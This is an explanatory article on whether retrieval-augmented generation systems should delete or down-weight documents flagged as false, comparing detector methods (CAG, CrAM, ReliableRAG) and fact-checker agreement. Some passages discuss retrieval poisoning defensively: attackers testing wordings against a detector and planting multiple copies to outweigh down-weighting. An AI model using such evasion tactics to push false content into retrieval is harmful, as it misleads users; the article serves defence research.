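Systems often reach a verdict when there isn't enough evidence for one. After the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, people read a sample of the evidence the systems had found and chose their own verdicts from it. The systems' verdicts matched 77% of the readers' "refuted" verdicts but only 24% of their "not enough evidence" verdicts. When readers chose "not enough evidence", the systems had called the claim refuted 41% of the time and supported 30% of the time. These figures are rough because the sample had fewer than 200 judgements, but in the contest itself, no system scored above 10% on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence".

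Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) showed in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* how this can turn into excessive suspicion. They asked models to write news articles based on 440 false claims and 400 true ones, in eight languages. In one set of tests, they added a check before Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote anything. The system searched the web, dropped results from sites on a list of unreliable sources, and passed five documents to a model that labelled the request "factual" or "non-factual". Llama wrote the article only if the label was "factual".

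The check cut the writing of false articles by up to 53%. Llama wrote nearly every true article requested without the check, but significantly fewer with it. The instructions for the check partly explain this. The model was supposed to answer "factual" if the documents supported the request and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, but the instructions didn't cover documents that did neither. Khan and colleagues think the model tended to answer "non-factual" in those cases.

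Both kinds of error depended on the language and the region. The check was most accurate on claims about the United States, and often did best on other regions when it searched in a language spoken there. It did poorly on claims about Cameroon when it searched in Turkish, and its accuracy in Igbo was low throughout. The check was tested on requests to write articles rather than on documents in a RAG system, but a filter with the same rule would make the same mistakes. It would delete accurate pages about places and subjects that few other sources cover, which a language model is least able to replace from memory.

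### What the error rates mean for a set of documents

Suppose 10 of 100 documents are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It flags 9 false documents and 9 true ones for deletion. Half of the deleted documents are therefore true, even though the detector classifies 90% of all the documents correctly.

The detector's precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually false, depends on how common false documents are. If *p* is the share of all documents that are false, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of true documents it flags, its precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows the same detector applied to 1,000 documents.

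| False documents | False ones deleted | True ones deleted | Precision | Share of remaining documents that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

The last column supports using the filter, because the remaining documents are much cleaner in every row. But the third column shows that the filter also removes true documents. Losing 99 true documents out of 990 may do no harm if the others repeat the same information, but it does a lot of harm if one of the 99 was the only page with the answer.

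Most published scores come from tests where the share of false claims is similar to that in the first row or even higher. Fact-checkers choose claims that look wrong, and Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of the fact-checks they processed concerned a claim that was sound as presented, so they had to write corrected versions of false claims to balance their test. Akhtar and colleagues point out that systems leaning towards "refuted" had an advantage in their contest because most of the claims were false. In a collection where nearly every document is accurate, a system with the same leaning would delete good documents.

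Hong and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of the true documents, and 96% of the documents it flagged were false. But a quarter of all the documents were false. If only 1% had been false and the detector's error rates had stayed the same, about 41% of the flagged documents would have been false.

That detector also missed about 35% of false documents (a recall of about 65%). If a search returns three false documents and the detector's errors are independent, it catches all three about 27% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65) and misses at least one the other 73%. With a recall of 90%, it would still miss at least one 27% of the time.

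The misses aren't independent when the documents have something in common. Three sites may have copied the same article, or three pages may concern an event that the detector has no information about. An attacker who can test drafts against the detector may also find one wording that passes and use it in all three documents. In the extreme case, the detector catches all three or misses all three. The chance that at least one survives then falls from 73% to 35%, but the chance that the language model receives all three, which agree with one another, rises from 4% to 35%.

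Using several detectors doesn't guarantee independent errors. If three detectors each independently flagged 10% of true claims as false, all three would wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 true claims. But in tests for *CAAFC* (2026), a fact-checking system, versions of GPT, Llama and Gemma all labelled the same 23 true AVeriTeC claims false. The main causes of error in those tests were evidence from the wrong date and models misreading what they were given. Three models that read the same outdated page are likely to make the same mistake.

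## Is it better to delete a doubtful document or to give it less weight?

A filter uses a detector's score only to decide whether to keep or delete a document, so it treats one that narrowly fails the same as an obvious fake. Down-weighting weights each document by its score, which should help most when the detector is unsure.

### What a cut-off throws away

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of them right, and a search returns three documents. Two give answer X, and documents like these are right 45% of the time. The third gives answer Y, and documents like it are right 60% of the time. A filter that deletes every document below 50% removes both X documents, and the model answers Y.

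Weighing all three documents favours X if their errors are independent and a wrong document is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers.

- If X is right, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.45 × 0.45 × (0.40/9), or about 0.0090.
- If Y is right, the chance is (0.55/9) × (0.55/9) × 0.60, or about 0.0022.

The evidence therefore favours X over Y by about 4 to 1. If all ten answers were equally likely at the start, X now has a probability of 72% and Y has 18%.

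*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives the general rule that, with *n* possible wrong answers, a source that is right with probability *A* multiplies the odds of its answer against any one rival by *nA*/(1 − *A*). This likelihood ratio is 9 × 0.45/0.55, or about 7.4, for each X document and 9 × 0.60/0.40, or 13.5, for the Y document. Multiplying the ratios for the two X documents gives about 54, which is four times the ratio for the Y document.

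A document that is usually wrong can be good evidence when there are many possible answers, because it is unlikely to give any particular wrong answer by mistake. Each X document had only a 6% chance of giving X by mistake. With ten possible answers, any document that is right more than 10% of the time supports the answer it gives. A 50% cut-off makes sense only for a question with two possible answers. In that case, a document that is right 45% of the time is slight evidence against its own answer, and the same three documents favour Y by 2.2 to 1.

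The result also depends on the two X documents being independent. If one copied the other, they count as one document, and Y is ahead by 13.5 to 7.4. Even a 29% chance that one copied the other is enough to make X and Y equally likely.

A common mistake has the same effect even when no source has copied another. If Y is right but half of all wrong documents on the subject give X, the chance of getting these three answers rises from 0.0022 to 0.045, and the evidence now favours Y by 5 to 1. Dong and colleagues reduce a source's vote by the probability that it copied, and a version of their method handles unevenly spread errors. Both versions need estimates of reliability drawn from many sources and questions.

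The arithmetic also assumes that the percentages are accurate, but documents that a language model rates 7 out of 10 aren't necessarily right 70% of the time.

### Weights in the ranking

The simplest way to apply a weight is when ranking documents. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. If forums had a weight of 0.3 and hospitals 0.9, a forum post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27, and a hospital page with a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.54. In a test on 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The test measured the ranking, and labels on the documents identified the poor sources.

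*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each paragraph by adding its relevance to β times the credibility of its source, where β sets how much credibility counts. A very relevant paragraph from a poor source can therefore still reach the model, whereas multiplying relevance by credibility would always exclude a source with a credibility of zero.

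Ranking a doubtful document lower can still remove it, because the system passes only the top few documents to the model. Unlike a filter, though, ranking removes the document only when better ones are available. If a doubtful forum post is the only page on the subject, the model still receives it.

### Grades in the prompt

A system can also pass the score to the language model and let the model take it into account. Ruotong Pan, Boxi Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to do this and called the method Credibility-aware Generation (CAG). Each document gets a grade of 3 (high), 2 (medium) or 1 (low), calculated in two steps:

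- freshness-adjusted relevance = max(*R* − floor(*T*/threshold), 1)
- grade = min(freshness-adjusted relevance, *S*)

*R* is a grade for how well the document matches the question, *T* is the document's age when the user asks, and *S* is a grade for the reliability of its source. A language model chooses a threshold for each question, from one week to six months. A document loses one grade for each full threshold period in its age, and its final grade is the lower of the two numbers.

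For a question about who runs a company, with a threshold of three months, a closely matching article that is four months old drops from 3 to 2. Its final grade is 2 if it comes from a reliable newspaper and 1 if it comes from a site with a source grade of 1. An accurate article can therefore get a low grade because it is old or off the subject, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a document is false.

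The researchers created training examples from existing sets of questions, grading the retrieved text by relevance alone. They gave GPT-3.5 each question, its graded text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the grades into account. They then trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations. The training loss, −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | question, graded documents, earlier words), is large when the model gives a low probability to the next word, *y*ᵢ, of the explanation.

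One test used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, each with four options. Language models wrote fake articles supporting a wrong option, and in the hardest version three quarters of the articles were fake. The researchers knew which articles were fake, so they gave every fake a low grade. The test therefore measures how well a model uses grades that catch every fake, but not how hard it is to produce such grades.

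In that version, the trained Llama 2 7B answered 44.2% of the questions correctly, Llama 2 13B 48.3% and Mistral 7B 61.3%. Guessing would score 25%. Among models without the training, the grades helped some more than others. ChatGPT rose from 23.1% to 40.8% when the prompt included them, but Llama 2 13B rose only from 20.4% to 22.7%.

In the paper's main results, Llama 2 70B's score falls from 43.0% to 27.9% when the model receives the grades, but an appendix lists its score without grades on the same test as 19.2%. The 19.2% figure is more plausible, because the model scored only 27.7% without grades when half of the articles were fake, and more fakes should not have raised its score. The grades therefore probably improved its performance.

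Grades lowered some models' scores on other tests. On 2WikiMHQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they cut the score of the untrained Llama 2 7B from 31.2% to 17.6%. Using grades from 0 to 9 instead of three levels lowered 13 of 16 scores.

Pan, Cao and colleagues also tried deleting the low-grade documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when these documents were deleted and when they were kept, for the fake news questions and for 321 questions where many of the retrieved articles were out of date or irrelevant.

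| | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | CAG-trained Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Out-of-date news** | | | | |
| All documents, no grades | 57.9 | 59.8 | 49.5 | – |
| All documents, with grades | 67.3 | 67.9 | 52.0 | 82.6 |
| Low-grade documents deleted | 76.9 | 80.0 | 62.9 | – |
| **Fake news** | | | | |
| All documents, no grades | 23.1 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| All documents, with grades | 40.8 | 31.5 | 22.7 | 44.2 |
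| Low-grade documents deleted | 29.1 | 22.3 | 17.9 | – |

The researchers conclude that keeping and grading documents is better than deleting them, because the CAG-trained model scored highest. But they tried deletion only with models that lacked CAG training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of keeping documents from the effect of training. On out-of-date news, every model without CAG training did better with deletion than with grades.

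In the fake news test, deletion removed every fake, yet five of the six off-the-shelf models did worse than guessing. The reason is unclear, but many genuine articles may also have had low grades because they matched the question poorly, so deletion removed them too. If so, the low scores were due more to crude grading than to deleting fakes.

The closest match to the CAG-trained Llama 2 7B is a copy trained on the same questions without grades or explanations. With low-grade documents deleted, the copy scored 40.8% on fake news, compared with 44.2% for the CAG model. The gap was much wider on out-of-date news, where the copy scored 64.2% and the CAG model scored 82.6%. But the CAG model had also learned to write out its reasoning, which could account for much of its lead in both tests.

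When the researchers gave a high grade to exactly the text that supported the right answer and a low grade to everything else, the CAG-trained Llama 2 7B gained an average of 14.4 points across three sets of questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, it rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. But deleting the low-graded text would also have left exactly the text the model needed, so the gain isn't evidence for keeping the low-graded text.

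### Less attention inside the model

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces a document's influence by changing the model's attention heads, without training the model. As the model processes the next word, each head gives every earlier word a weight that determines how much the model draws on it, and the weights add up to 1. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads.

CrAM first rescales the credibility scores of the retrieved documents so that they run from 0 to 1. If *s* is a document's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the set, its factor is:

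factor = (*s* − min)/(max − min)

CrAM multiplies each word's attention weight by its document's factor, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The words of the question have a factor of 1. Suppose an attention head gives a total weight of 0.2 to the question, 0.5 to the document naming Einstein and 0.3 to the one naming Röntgen. If the Einstein document has the lower score, its factor is 0 and the other document's is 1. The weights become 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which are rescaled to 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

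CrAM always gives the lowest-scoring document a factor of 0, however high its score is. Documents with scores of 8, 5 and 1 get factors of 1, 0.57 and 0. Three accurate documents with scores of 10, 10 and 9 get factors of 1, 1 and 0, so an accurate document loses all influence in the attention heads that CrAM changes. It still has some influence, but only through the heads that CrAM doesn't change.

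To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues measure how much each one contributes to wrong answers:

1. They give the model a question and a set of documents, one of which supports a wrong answer, and record the probability *P*₀ that the model gives that answer.
2. They set the false document's factor to 0 in a single head and record the new probability, *P*₁.
3. They average *P*₀ − *P*₁ over 100 questions and rank the heads by the result.
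4. They use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change.

For the main test, the researchers combined four Wikipedia passages per question with one false article written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also rated each document from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. Given a random genuine passage and a random fake, it rated the genuine one higher about 80% of the time. The exclusion method deleted documents rated below a cut-off. The researchers also ran CrAM with perfect ratings, 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for every fake. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

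| | Qwen1.5 7B, NQ | Llama 2 13B, NQ | Llama 3 8B, NQ | Qwen1.5 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean documents | 27.6 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Fake added, no defence | 10.5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5's scores, exclusion | 21.6 | 23.7 | 26.6 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM | 23.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
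| Perfect scores, CrAM | 29.1 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |

With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat exclusion in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Given the ten-answer example, we would expect this from an unreliable detector. But the margin is small compared with what exclusion had already recovered, and it could depend on the cut-off, which Deng and colleagues don't report. Both methods did better than putting the scores in the prompt, which lowered Llama 2's result on TriviaQA from 28.0% to 20.5%.

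Deng and colleagues did not include exclusion in the test with perfect scores, but its result is easy to work out. Any cut-off between 1 and 10 would remove the fake passage and keep the four Wikipedia passages, so exclusion would match the first row of the table. CrAM scored higher than that row on Natural Questions for all three models. On TriviaQA, it scored 2.4 points lower for Qwen, 2.6 points lower for Llama 2 and 0.1 points higher for Llama 3.

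A model could do better with a fake document in its input than without one, and Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the fakes revealed the right answer by denying it. They had told GPT-3.5 to write fakes arguing for the wrong answer "rather than" the correct one, so a fake about the Nobel Prize might state that Einstein won it and Röntgen did not. A model that gave less weight to the false claim could still pick up Röntgen's name.

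An appendix to the preprint *CrAM* (2024) tests this explanation by replacing the right answer in the fakes with "xxx". With perfect credibility scores, CrAM then did worse than before for every model on both sets of questions, and it trailed the results from the four clean documents alone in four of the six comparisons. It was ahead only for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Natural Questions, by 1.0 and 0.7 points. The original results therefore overstate what a model gains from keeping a fake that never mentions the right answer. People who spread false claims often mention the truth in order to deny it, though, so keeping their documents could sometimes help in practice.

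The choice of heads matters, at least for Llama 3. When Deng and colleagues changed every head, Llama 3's results with perfect credibility scores fell from 36.9% to 22.4% on Natural Questions and from 64.4% to 51.5% on TriviaQA. A factor of 0 in every head should make a fake document almost invisible to the model, much as deletion does. The results for Qwen and Llama 2 were within 5 points of the clean row, but Llama 3 fell 11 to 13 points short of it, which the formula doesn't explain.

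CrAM needs access to the model's internal weights. A company that uses a model through another company's online service can delete documents or put grades in the prompt, but it usually can't change attention heads.

### Scoring single facts

The methods so far give one score to a whole document, although a mostly accurate page can contain one false sentence. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score individual facts instead. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Wilhelm Röntgen – was the first recipient in 1901 of – the Nobel Prize in Physics". Each fact gets a reliability score:

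*R* = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

Relevance is the similarity between the fact and the question. Credibility is a language model's rating of the fact, based on the model's own knowledge. The researchers set α to 0.4, which gives relevance a weight of 0.4 and credibility a weight of 0.6. Suppose a true fact about Röntgen and a false one about Einstein both have a relevance of 0.9. If credibility runs from 0 to 1, and the model rates the true fact 1 and the false one 0, the Röntgen fact scores 0.96 and the Einstein fact scores 0.36.

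ReliableRAG is designed for questions that require several facts, such as which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use for its mascot. The system selects the highest-scoring facts, and a language model chooses the ones that best help to answer the question. The system adds each chosen fact to the question, scores the remaining facts again and repeats the process, building several chains of facts in parallel. In the Oregon example, a false document gave Mickey Mouse as the answer, but the best chain linked the Oregon deal to Donald Duck and Donald Duck to 1934.

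This method weights first and then deletes, because the model that writes the answer receives only the best chains. On HotpotQA, one of the three question sets tested, Llama 3 8B received an average of 156 tokens (words or parts of words) of retrieved text, compared with 580 under ordinary retrieval.

The table gives exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B in per cent. Every row except the first includes one false document per question. Perfect scores are 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for false ones. Estimated scores come from a language model, GLM-4-Flash.

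| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents, ordinary retrieval | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| False document added, no defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Perfect scores, CrAM | 50.8 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Perfect scores, ReliableRAG's formula on whole documents | 47.9 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| Perfect scores, ReliableRAG | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| Estimated scores, exclusion | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
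| Estimated scores, CrAM | 33.4 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Estimated scores, ReliableRAG | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

With perfect scores, ReliableRAG did better than ordinary retrieval from clean documents, so it must do more than cancel the effect of the false document. Applying the same formula to whole documents only roughly matched that baseline, which is about what deleting the false document would achieve. The extra gain therefore seems to come from splitting documents into facts and chaining them, which probably helps with questions of this kind even when no document is false.

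Using estimated scores lowered ReliableRAG's performance by 10 to 16 points. GLM-4-Flash scored a genuine document above a false one about 86% of the time, but it scored a fact from a genuine document above one from a false document only about 67% of the time. Some of that difference is harmless, because false documents also contain true facts that deserve high scores. But a model also has less context for judging a short statement than a full page.

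A second version of ReliableRAG gives the answering model the full documents that the selected facts came from. With perfect scores, this version did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 55.1%. With estimated scores, it fell to 32.3%, below the result for excluding documents, because a mistake about one fact can bring back a whole false document.

Exclusion beat CrAM in seven of nine comparisons with estimated scores, across three models and three sets of questions. This is the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found, but it does not clearly favour deletion. Jiang and colleagues' version of exclusion also puts the scores in the prompt, and its results never differed by more than 0.2 points from those of using the scores in the prompt without exclusion. Their cut-off apparently removed very few documents that mattered. The comparison is therefore mostly between two ways of giving a doubtful document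 less weight, and neither was reliably better.

### When deletion is the safer choice

Deletion is safer when someone may have planted the documents. Weights add up, so an attacker can make up for a low weight by planting more copies. In the ten-answer example, a document that is right only 20% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 0.2/0.8, or 2.25. Four such documents have a combined ratio of about 26, which outweighs the 13.5 of the document that is right 60% of the time. If one attacker wrote all four, they aren't independent evidence and should get no weight.

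Deletion is also safer when a document has nothing to contribute, even if it was once accurate. An article naming last year's company president is little use to someone asking who holds the job today, and it can easily mislead a model. This fits the results on out-of-date news, where deletion worked better than grades for every model without CAG training.

The choice also depends on the model that writes the answer, because some models may follow a document despite a clear warning. An operator who can neither train the model nor change its attention heads should test whether it responds to grades before relying on them. If it doesn't, deletion is the better option.

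Wrongly deleting a page does the most harm when it is the only one on its subject. To limit this harm, the system can delete only the documents that are almost certainly false and give the other flagged documents less weight.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between a vetted collection, which a service can trust but which won't cover every question, and the open web, which covers almost everything but with uneven quality. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can be much worse than none, so strict deletion makes sense there, provided the system tells the user when it has no acceptable source left instead of letting the model answer from memory.

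## Whose judgement does the detector carry, and when is one authority enough?

Even a detector that rarely errs has to get its idea of the truth from somewhere. Schlichtkrull states the objection to this in two sentences, which leave some steps for the reader to fill in. In full, the argument runs:

1. A detector's verdicts come from its training data or its evidence store.
2. Historians and journalists compare several sources and tell readers about each one's interests.
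3. A model that answers people's questions should meet the standard we set for human experts.
4. A system that deletes documents on a detector's word therefore gives one body of data more trust than good practice allows.

This combines two complaints that need different remedies: the authority behind the detector may be wrong, and the user can't see that anyone has judged the documents. A notice saying "We removed three documents that contradict our encyclopaedia" would reveal the judgement but wouldn't fix errors in the encyclopaedia. Checking against a second encyclopaedia might catch some of those errors, but the user still wouldn't know that documents had been judged.

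### Is there really only one source?

The premise about where verdicts come from fits a trained classifier or a detector with a fixed evidence store, but it fits other designs less well. MIRAGE compares the retrieved documents with one another, and FilterRAG checks for signs of planted text, not whether the text is true.

Even a single set of labels can reflect the work of many people. At the American site FactCheck.org, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), four people revise most articles before publication. A detector trained on such verdicts learns the results of the careful comparison that Schlichtkrull recommends, but not the reasons, because a training example usually reduces a whole article to a claim and a label. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) also reviews its members' work and requires them to disclose any interests that might affect a source's accuracy. In IFCN's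 *The Washington Post Fact Checker*, the reviewer found that the newspaper's fact-checkers clearly set out their rating system, sources, corrections policy and ownership, but someone using a filter trained on their ratings would see none of this information.

For most claims, only one organisation has given a verdict. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations. These covered 113,762 different claims, and more than one organisation had checked only 2,977 of them (2.6%). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the matching program required claims to be very similar to count as the same.

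A language model assigned some of the labels in this collection. The organisations word their verdicts in many ways, so Altuncu and colleagues converted them to six standard ratings. They matched the short, common verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, then trained a language model on those to label the remaining 46,000 or so. The model was right 84.9% of the time in a test, and the researchers reviewed its lowest-confidence labels. A detector trained on the whole collection would take about two fifths of its labels from another model's classifications of fact-checks.

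The labels also reflect what editors choose to check. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 8.0% of the verdicts in the same collection are "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and rated 73.7% of its claims true. A detector trained on the collection could learn the same bias towards "false" that gave some systems an advantage in the AVeriTeC contest.

The premise about good practice also needs qualifying, because historians do throw sources out. A historian who discovers that a letter is forged won't count it even as weak evidence for what it says, though it may be good evidence of what the forger wanted people to believe. Good practice allows historians to exclude a source, but they should give reasons that others can examine. Schlichtkrull's argument is therefore strongest against a filter that deletes documents without explanation, and on subjects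 where another competent judge might have kept them.

### How far fact-checkers agree

It matters whose verdicts train the detector because competent fact-checkers can disagree. An early comparison, Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), examined 1,503 fact-checks by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, and the two organisations agreed on just 49 of them (64%). Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes an earlier draft in which Lim reported a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but less well on statements in between.

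A larger study reached a much more favourable conclusion. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used a program to find 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "Satire" | 98 |
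| The two organisations stressed different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but differed on a key point | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was over a newspaper column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed on what Carson wrote, but Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include all Americans.

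But a filter has to either keep or delete each document, and the explanations in the table don't determine which. When Lee and colleagues merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", the two organisations still differed on 193 of the 749 claims, or 26%. That figure overstates the disagreement, because some of the pairs weren't the same claim. In a test reported in *Matching claims appendix* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), only three quarters of the pairs the matching program produced were correct. Still, two detectors trained on the two sets of ratings would have learned different labels for a fair number of claims.

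Fact-checkers agree most about the worst falsehoods. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse with the *Washington Post*'s list of his false and misleading statements. The list included 77.4% of them. When both organisations had graded a statement, their grades correlated moderately (0.45). The two organisations agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade, but the *Post*'s grades for "Half True" statements looked close to random.

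Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false, and differ mainly on how false it is. Their data can't fully establish this because the *Post*'s list had no true statements in it. If the *Post* had checked a statement missing from the list and found nothing wrong, the study would have counted it as unchecked.

Both of these studies used claims that the organisations had chosen themselves. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can settle, but a filter has to judge whatever the search returns. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, came closer to that situation by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. The fact-checkers could rate an article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell.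 All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. The kappa was 0.38. Their accuracy scores also correlated less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69). Facebook had picked out doubtful articles, so ordinary pages would probably produce less disagreement. Allen and colleagues advise against relying on any single fact-checker.

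Written guidelines don't eliminate disagreement between judges. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about politics and the news. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.83 when the task was to identify the type of source an answer cited. Most of the disagreement about claims was over how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Specialists who knew the same facts could still disagree on whether "most" was fair.

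The software that Wilde and colleagues built to apply the same guidelines was stricter than the specialists. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the software had rated false and the specialists had rated true, and found the software's rating correct or defensible in 60% of them. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An editor might correct the word "all" and keep the article, but a filter as strict as the software would delete it. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute's news site, describes assigning a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one. A detector copies the editorial decision about how strict to be, along with the facts.

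### How far ratings of news sites agree

A detector can avoid judging claims by using a list of reliable sites, and the people who write such lists agree fairly well. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) reports how well a separate list agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on which of 1,677 sites were untrustworthy. The agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.84.

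But two raters can rank sites in the same order and still disagree about which ones fail. NewsGuard's guideline is that a site scoring below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 generally fails basic standards. That cut-off would fail 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers and 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Much of the gap arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites, while Ad Fontes rated mostly good ones. Comparing raters' scores for the same site is fairer, and Lin and colleagues list some of these scores.

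| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, a filter would accept the *New York Times* and reject Breitbart under all three sets of ratings. It would accept the *Chicago Tribune* and Common Dreams under two of the sets and delete everything from both outlets under the third.

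Lin and colleagues also point out that poor sites often reprint accurate stories from news agencies, and Wilde and colleagues found that chatbots with the best sources didn't always give the most accurate answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest for its sources, at 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for sources, and 91.1% of its answers were free of them. The comparison covers only four models, and a model can misreport a good source, so we can't conclude much about the sites themselves. The result is still a reason not to treat a list of approved sites as a check on facts.

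Many researchers rely on Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), including Schlichtkrull, who took the background texts from it. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that MBFC's ratings of roughly 10,000 outlets are one person's opinions. MBFC itself warns that its method is "not a tested scientific method".

MBFC scores an outlet's credibility with points. An outlet gets up to 4 for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of bias, up to 2 for the size of its audience, and 1 for being at least ten years old. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country restricts the press. A total of 6 or more usually means high credibility, and 3 to 5 means medium. For example, a newer outlet with a "high" factual record (3 points), a slight lean to the left (2) and a medium-sized audience (1) scores 6, for high credibility. If it published the same articles from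 a country in MBFC's lowest category for freedom, it would score 4, for medium credibility.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues see a sign of political slant in the fact that 12 of 13 countries with which the United States has strained relations are in that lowest category. This is weak evidence on its own, because MBFC takes most of these scores from Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House, and many of the countries, such as North Korea, do severely restrict the press. But the points system marks down even accurate outlets for the government they work under, so it is a poor basis for deleting their articles.

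These faults in the method don't prove the ratings are wrong, and the ratings broadly match those of other raters. However, raters can share a bias, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging several sets of ratings won't remove it. Schlichtkrull avoids part of the problem by discarding MBFC's ratings of bias and credibility and keeping only the written reports.

Coverage is a more practical limit. Schlichtkrull used 40 sources in experiments with people. MBFC had reports on 29 of them, and 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes MBFC's perspective as US-centred. Of the 25 fact-checking outlets examined in *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024), 11 were in neither MBFC nor the Interactive Media Bias Chart. A filter that accepted only sites rated by MBFC or the chart would delete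 everything from those 11 outlets.

### When the verdict changes

A label records what someone concluded on a particular day. In April 2021, a claim spread that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Lee and colleagues report that Snopes rated it "Unproven" on April 9 and PolitiFact rated it "False" on April 12. A developer would have had grounds to delete pages repeating the claim if they had copied the available verdicts on April 13, but not if they had copied them on April 10.

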